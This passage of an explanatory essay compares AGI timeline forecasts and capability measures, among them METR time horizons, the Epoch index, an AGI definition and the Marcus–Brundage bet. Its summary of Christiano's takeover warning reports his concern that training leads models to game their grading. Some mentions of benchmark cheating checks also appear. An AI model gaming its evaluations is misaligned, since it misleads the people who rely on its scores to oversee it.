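All of these causes probably operate at once, and the first helps to explain the third. AI is most useful where a computer can check the result, and AI research has more of this kind of work than most jobs do. People disagree about how much each cause contributes. Anyone who thinks most of the gap comes from unreliable AI has good reason to discount the scores, but also to watch the Remote Labor Index closely. It rose quickly, from 2.5% to about 16% in eight months, and in the table above the savings grow fastest as reliability approaches 100%.

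### Why do timelines still differ by decades?

People who have seen the same results now give strikingly different forecasts.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work | AGI | Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI" |
| Benjamin Todd | AI almost fully automates research at Anthropic | Plausibly by the end of 2027 |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
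| Jaffe and Sherburn, extending the TasteVal trend | Superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability | Median in late 2028 |
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | High risk within three years |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | AI beats top professionals at all non-physical work | Median of 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | The same | Median of 2050 |

Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Mollick in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Legg's estimate appears in Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026), and Christiano gave his warning in a lecture that Forbes Australia covered in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). The last two rows come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Todd's date comes from extending Anthropic's internal data on automation. Jaffe and Sherburn call their figure a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. When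 they put their trend into an existing model of AI progress, the model's median moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

Some of this disagreement is about words. By "jagged", Mollick means that the model is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. A person who insists that AGI must have no serious weaknesses could accept all his observations and still say that Fable 5.2 is not AGI. To check whether two people disagree about more than definitions, one can ask both which jobs AI will be able to do a year from now and see whether their answers differ.

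Legg's dates and the panels' also differ partly because they define the milestone differently. Legg uses "minimal AGI" to mean AI that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. The panels' milestone requires AI to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system that did this in 95% of those occupations would not qualify. The date therefore depends on the hardest occupation, just as the bet's requirement of 80% in every MMLU subject depends on the hardest subject. The panels' dates also assume that the milestone comes this century, so their unconditional dates would be somewhat later.

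But the definition alone probably doesn't account for all twenty years. Someone who agreed with both Legg and the panels would have to think that AI will probably match ordinary people before 2028, then take about two decades to surpass the best professionals in the remaining occupations. That is possible if the last few jobs depend on trust or on knowledge that no one has written down, but it will seem unlikely to anyone who believes that AI already doubles the speed of AI research. So Legg and the panels also disagree about how much AI research will speed up, and whether that will be enough to overcome AI's remaining weaknesses.

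Christiano's warning is compatible with much longer timelines than it seems, because a risk can be high without being above 50%. Someone could put the chance of a takeover by the end of 2029 at 15%, consider that alarmingly high, and still have a median of 2045 for the panels' milestone. His reasons also have little to do with jobs. He worries that training rewards models for getting high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. A model could be dangerous in this way and still be mediocre at some jobs, such as graphic design.

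His forecast has changed a lot, though. In February 2022 he expected that an AI winning IMO gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 to only about 40%. His later forecast of a high risk of takeover by 2029 is much more urgent, so the medal can account for only a small part of the change.

The panels' forecasts may also be out of date, because their members answered in April and May 2026, before METR's assessment, OpenAI's pretraining record and the AI proofs of that autumn. Mowshowitz reports that the METR assessment alone led many people to shorten their timelines. The superforecasters had also expected much lower benchmark scores than AI reached after 2022, which is another reason for caution. However, their current forecast is about work, where progress has been slower than the scores suggested.

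Todd's extrapolation, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027, can be tested long before the others. If people at Anthropic are still choosing the important experiments at the end of that year, and the company is still moving only about twice as fast as it used to, nostalgebraist's explanation will seem much more plausible than it does now.

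## Which measures do forecasters use now, and are they better?

Forecasts that differ by two decades should predict different test results, but forecasters can no longer use most of the tests in the 2022 bet to tell who is right, because leading models score near the ceiling of MMLU and MATH and have earned full marks at the IMO. Forecasters now look instead at the length of tasks AI can complete, at indexes that combine many tests, and at lists of abilities or achievements that would together amount to AGI.

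### What does a good milestone need?

A milestone must leave room for improvement on the best current score. Faulty answer keys can make the highest achievable score lower than it appears, as they did for MMLU. The tasks should also be new or secret. Some models could recite MATH problems from their opening words, but no model could have memorised the 2025 IMO problems. The scoring must also be accurate, unlike that of APPS, which accepted wrong programs, or SWE-bench Verified, which rejected correct ones.

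To interpret a score, forecasters need to know how people do on the same tasks under the same conditions. MMLU's expert score was partly an educated guess, and MATH's human scores came from six students. TasteVal has a better human comparison because its experts and models worked under the same limits and used the same AI to write their code.

Forecasters should also say in advance what reaching a milestone would mean. Christiano did this when he wrote how much an IMO gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI. Barnett and his critics never agreed on what reaching their milestones would show, so the results could not settle their argument.

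Meeting all these requirements at once is becoming difficult, because tasks that are hard enough for the best models are also hard for people to write and mark. Marro and colleagues use the term "post-comprehension regime" for the point at which people can no longer do this reliably. They suggest having AI models write questions for one another and search for mistakes in the answers. An answer counts as correct if no model finds an error that survives scrutiny. When the models judging a claimed error disagree, people rule only on that claim. Deciding whether a counterexample refutes one step, for example, is much easier than checking a 50-page proof.

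In a trial on mathematics with eight models, this method gave stable rankings that correlated well with ordinary benchmarks. But a wrong answer can pass if every critic misses the error. The method also ranks models only against one another, so a forecaster would not know how they compare with people.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's time horizon compares models directly with people. It is how long a human expert takes to complete tasks at which a model has a 50% chance of success. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and explains the current version in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

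METR first pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. The model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks the results. Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

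Here t is the human time for a task and p is the model's chance of success. The left side is the log odds of success, which is zero when p is 50%. METR chooses α and β to fit the results, and β is the amount by which the log odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Suppose a model gets these results:

| Human time | Success rate | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | 1.2 |
| 30 minutes | 65% | 0.6 |
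| 2 hours | 35% | −0.6 |
| 4 hours | 23% | −1.2 |

The log odds fall by 0.6 with each doubling, so they reach zero at one hour. The model's time horizon is therefore one hour, even though it attempted no task of that length. The same curve gives an 80% success rate at about 12 minutes and 99% at about 18 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. But an employer who wants to stop checking the AI's work needs a success rate close to 99%, so an AI with a long 50% horizon may save less labour than it seems to.

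A one-hour horizon refers to the time a task takes people, and models usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of solving a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

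| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4 minutes |
| o3 (April 2025) | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (measured May 2026) | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | About a work week |

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives the GPT-4 figure, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the Mythos figure. The last row comes from press coverage of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for that figure and for a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR's first paper found a doubling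 time of about seven months since 2019.

Even people who follow the measure closely have underestimated its growth. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative. If a work week is 40 hours, Astra had reached the upper end of her range by autumn.

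### How accurate are the horizons?

METR has too few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. The suite that METR (2026) released in January has 228 tasks, of which only 31 take people eight hours or more. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update added tasks that should take people far longer, but timing people on them is expensive. If four experts each attempt the same 40-hour task, METR has to pay for 160 hours of work.

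METR often has to use estimates instead. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the human times in the January suite come from an expert's judgement or a similar substitute, because METR had no valid timings for those tasks. Cotra notes that estimates are more common for the long tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human completion times matter. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

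That is reassuring for forecasters, because their dates depend much more on the doubling time than on today's exact horizon. A work year is about 2,000 hours, or 5.6 doublings from a 40-hour horizon. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach a work-year horizon in 20 months. If today's true horizon is 2.3 times shorter, that date is only about four months later. If horizons double every 6.5 months, the average since 2019, it takes 37 months.

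ErnestScribbler could not rule out one error that would affect the doubling time. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. The human times for those tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and METR would be underestimating how fast the horizons are growing.

A doubling of the horizon may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 therefore required much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth after GPT-4 thus reflected relatively little improvement. The growth since early 2025 is stronger evidence of improvement, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises fairly steadily with length.

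### Do the horizons apply to real work?

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a day of anyone's job. Its tasks come with clear instructions, and a program can mark the answers. METR also times people who are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, so someone who knows the project would often be faster. Success rates dropped substantially when METR had people judge the whole of an AI's work instead of relying on automatic tests.

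The November update therefore included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both findings fit the weak results on choosing research proposals and suggest that a single horizon cannot describe both kinds of work.

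*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside the companies. Naam's figures imply that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons Naam estimated from the same models' benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long.

Part of this gap is expected. Employees know their own code, so a job that takes them 12 minutes might take one of METR's contractors an hour. Some real requests are also impossible to fulfil, and if these made up more than a fifth of the total, no model could reach 80% success at any task length. METR's published horizons usually refer to 50% success, which gives a much longer horizon than 80% for the same model and tasks.

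Naam's claim about growth matters more for timelines. If the horizon for real work were 33 times shorter but doubled just as fast, AI would reach any given length about five doublings later, or a year and a half at the recent pace. METR has found similar exponential trends at different levels in several fields, which supports the idea of a fixed delay. But Naam says OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. Four months at one company is a short record, though, and horizons on METR's tasks have also risen in uneven steps.

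### How does one index combine many tests?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the combined score METR used in its study of Anthropic, relies on item-response theory. This method from educational testing estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. In a simple version, the log odds of a correct answer equal the model's ability minus the test's difficulty.

Suppose an old model scores 73% on an easy test and 27% on a hard one. The log odds are about 1 and −1, so the hard test is two units harder. A new model takes only the hard test and scores 73%, so its ability is two units higher than the old model's, and it should score about 95% on the easy test. This puts both models on the same scale.

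The ECI can therefore outlast any one benchmark. When models saturate a test, Epoch AI can add a harder one, as long as enough models have taken both. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index is harder to interpret because it has no outside unit like METR's hours. A rise of ten points doesn't show which jobs AI can now do. If developers train their models for the tests in the index, the score will rise faster than general ability. Hong found that even the top two models on the index did not meet Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

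### Can a list of abilities define AGI?

Dan Hendrycks led the work on MMLU, MATH and APPS. In October 2025, after models had reached high scores on these tests, he and his co-authors published *A Definition of AGI*, which divides a total score equally among ten abilities. Seven are knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, vision, hearing and speed. The other three concern memory: holding information briefly, storing it long term and retrieving it accurately. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities using a century of test results.

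GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned all ten points in mathematics and in reading and writing, and nine out of ten for knowledge. Hendrycks's earlier tests had mostly covered these areas. It earned no points for long-term memory storage, because it could not keep what it had learned from recent experience. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so these scores no longer describe the best models.

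The gain of 30 points took 29 months. At that pace, AI would gain the remaining 43 points by early 2029. But this extrapolation is unsafe because GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-4 on memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. AI needs all three abilities to reach 100%, and there is no upward trend in them to extend.

The total can also hide a serious weakness. A model with perfect scores on everything except memory storage would get 90%, but an employee who forgot each day's work overnight would be far less than 90% as useful. So the lowest of the ten scores may be a better measure of how close AGI is than the total.

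The definition describes what an AI must be able to do, with examples, and lets assessors use the best tests available at the time, whereas MMLU is a fixed set of questions. Assessors can replace a test when it leaks or saturates, but two careful assessors may give the same model different scores. Hendrycks and his co-authors also say that the score does not directly predict automation or economic effects. A score of 100% might therefore be neither necessary nor sufficient for AI to transform the economy.

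### A second bet, with stricter terms

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent sceptic of generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

An ordinary adult might manage four of the tasks set for AI: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing accurate short biographies and obituaries, and learning almost any new video game within hours. Two need an expert: writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and reliably producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The last four would be hard even for the world's best people: writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar, making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize,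 and translating written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

| Term | 2022 bet | Marcus and Brundage |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for AI to win | Two of seven | Eight of ten |
| Who decides | Mostly published scores and error rates | A panel of judges |
| Physical tasks | A dish robot and self-driving software | None |
| Separate systems | Allowed for different milestones | Some tailoring, but not ten completely separate systems |
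| Task that nobody has tried | Not met | May count if the judges think AI could do it at modest cost |
| What a win for AI would mean | Disputed | Both sides call it strong evidence of generality |

The rule about untried tasks avoids the problem with APPS, where AI may be good enough but nobody seems to have published a qualifying score. Marcus and Brundage suggest about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task as a guide to modest cost.

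If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. To break even at those stakes, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning. If the ten tasks were independent, each would need about an 89% chance of success, compared with 23% per milestone in the even-odds bet of 2022. Marcus and Brundage say the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and that readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

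Brundage wins only if AI fails no more than two of the ten tasks, so it must produce a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery. One reader objected that these three would show much more than AGI, since very few people can do any of them. A win for Brundage would therefore be strong evidence of general ability, but a loss would be weak evidence that AGI is far off, because he would lose even if AI did the other seven tasks perfectly.

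No task officially counts as met until the judges rule. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 are the best candidates for the scientific discovery, but the terms allow little or no human involvement, and Levent Alpöge guided Claude for months on the Riemann hypothesis. The judges would also have to decide whether a mathematical proof counts as a scientific discovery.

AI has shown that it can write enormous proofs in Lean, but the bet requires a faithful translation of an existing proof, and the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not match the written argument. A later clarification proposes testing AI on 20 papers from different areas and requiring success on all of them. A system with a 97% chance of success on each paper would have only a 54% chance of passing.

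The other eight tasks are defined with words such as "engaging" and "reliably", so benchmark scores cannot show whether a model can do them. People have to test current models on new films, novels and games.

| Requirement | Time horizon | ECI | AGI score | Marcus–Brundage bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room at the top | Little, until METR has more long tasks | Yes, while harder tests exist | Yes, at least for GPT-5 | Yes |
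| New or hidden tasks | Some are private | Depends on each benchmark | Assessors can choose new ones | New films, novels and games |
| Sound scoring | Automatic, with human checks for cheating | Depends on each benchmark | Depends on the assessor | Judges' opinion |
| Matched human comparison | Yes, for most tasks | No | Adapts tests designed for people | Human standards, but no measured comparison |
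| Stated link to the outcome | No, and METR warns against assuming one | No | Defines AGI but does not predict automation | Agreed in advance |

The time horizon has the best human comparison, and the bet has the clearest agreement on what success would mean. Forecasters would want one measure with both strengths. Until one exists, the time horizon is more useful for tracking the pace of progress, and the bet for deciding whether AI has become general.

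### How good is the evidence behind the forecasts?

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as a forecast of AI milestones, but the public data could not support the analysis. The paper instead audits 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions, up to 12 August 2026. A forecast based on computing power needs systems whose training compute and METR time horizon are both known, and only seven of the 62 qualified. Developers had not disclosed enough to estimate compute for 19 of the 27 closed systems, and none of the 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, had a METR time horizon.

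Costa also found that METR had produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the record, or 73%. If METR's tasks share a flaw, all 52 results could be wrong in the same way. The 73% figure overstates METR's dominance in AI testing generally, because Costa chose systems partly for an analysis that relied on METR's data. But many forecasters rely on the same data, so a shared flaw could affect their forecasts too.

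Changing a test can make AI progress look faster. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured with both its first task suite and the one from January 2026. A doubling on the first suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the second. Anyone who joined the two series would therefore see an apparent speed-up when the test changed. METR's own estimate of the doubling time since 2023 likewise fell from 165 days with the first suite to 131 with the second.

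Costa could not tell whether the move from MMLU to MMLU-Pro had a similar effect. Among the six models with scores on both, gains on MMLU-Pro were about 1.3 times as large as the corresponding gains on MMLU in percentage points, but about equal in log odds. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion would require 23 to 31 models with scores on both tests, and recommends rerunning a fixed group of open models whenever a benchmark changes. Forecasters should also state the exact version, tools and computing budget, and test their method on past data before trusting the dates it predicts.

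Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues reviewed the forecasts themselves for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026). The review covers surveys of experts, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and scenarios. Language models wrote most of the first draft, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

The review found that forecasts from all these methods had moved towards earlier dates, and it treats the agreement as stronger evidence because it considers the methods independent. Costa's audit gives a reason to doubt that independence. Forecasters who answer surveys and trade on markets see the same METR chart and read one another's predictions, so a flaw in the chart could shift the forecasts from every method at once.

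Sarma and colleagues also show how much a forecast depends on wording. In a survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires companies to put the machines to work, was 2116. But better definitions alone will not settle the dispute about timelines, because people with similar training and the same data still disagree after agreeing on definitions.

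Several of the review's eight recommendations concern measurement. It recommends that funders pay for continuous testing outside the AI companies, with secret questions and benchmarks that change every month, because leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. It also calls for independent researchers to check influential forecasting models against events. It advises governments to plan for several possible futures instead of a single date, and to decide in advance which observations would make them revise their plans.

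One of its two examples of such a trigger is AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. From a 40-hour horizon, METR's measure would reach a month of work in about seven months, after two doublings at the recent pace. That would not be enough to meet the trigger, because the horizon means success on half of a set of well-specified tasks, and a real project's requirements change along the way.

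The other trigger is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. This is much closer to what Barnett's critics feared in 2022 than any exam score is, but only the AI companies have the data. Sarma and colleagues want the companies to measure it in a standard way, but expect each to be reluctant to share its results unless its competitors do too. METR ran into this problem in its study of Anthropic, which is heavily redacted.
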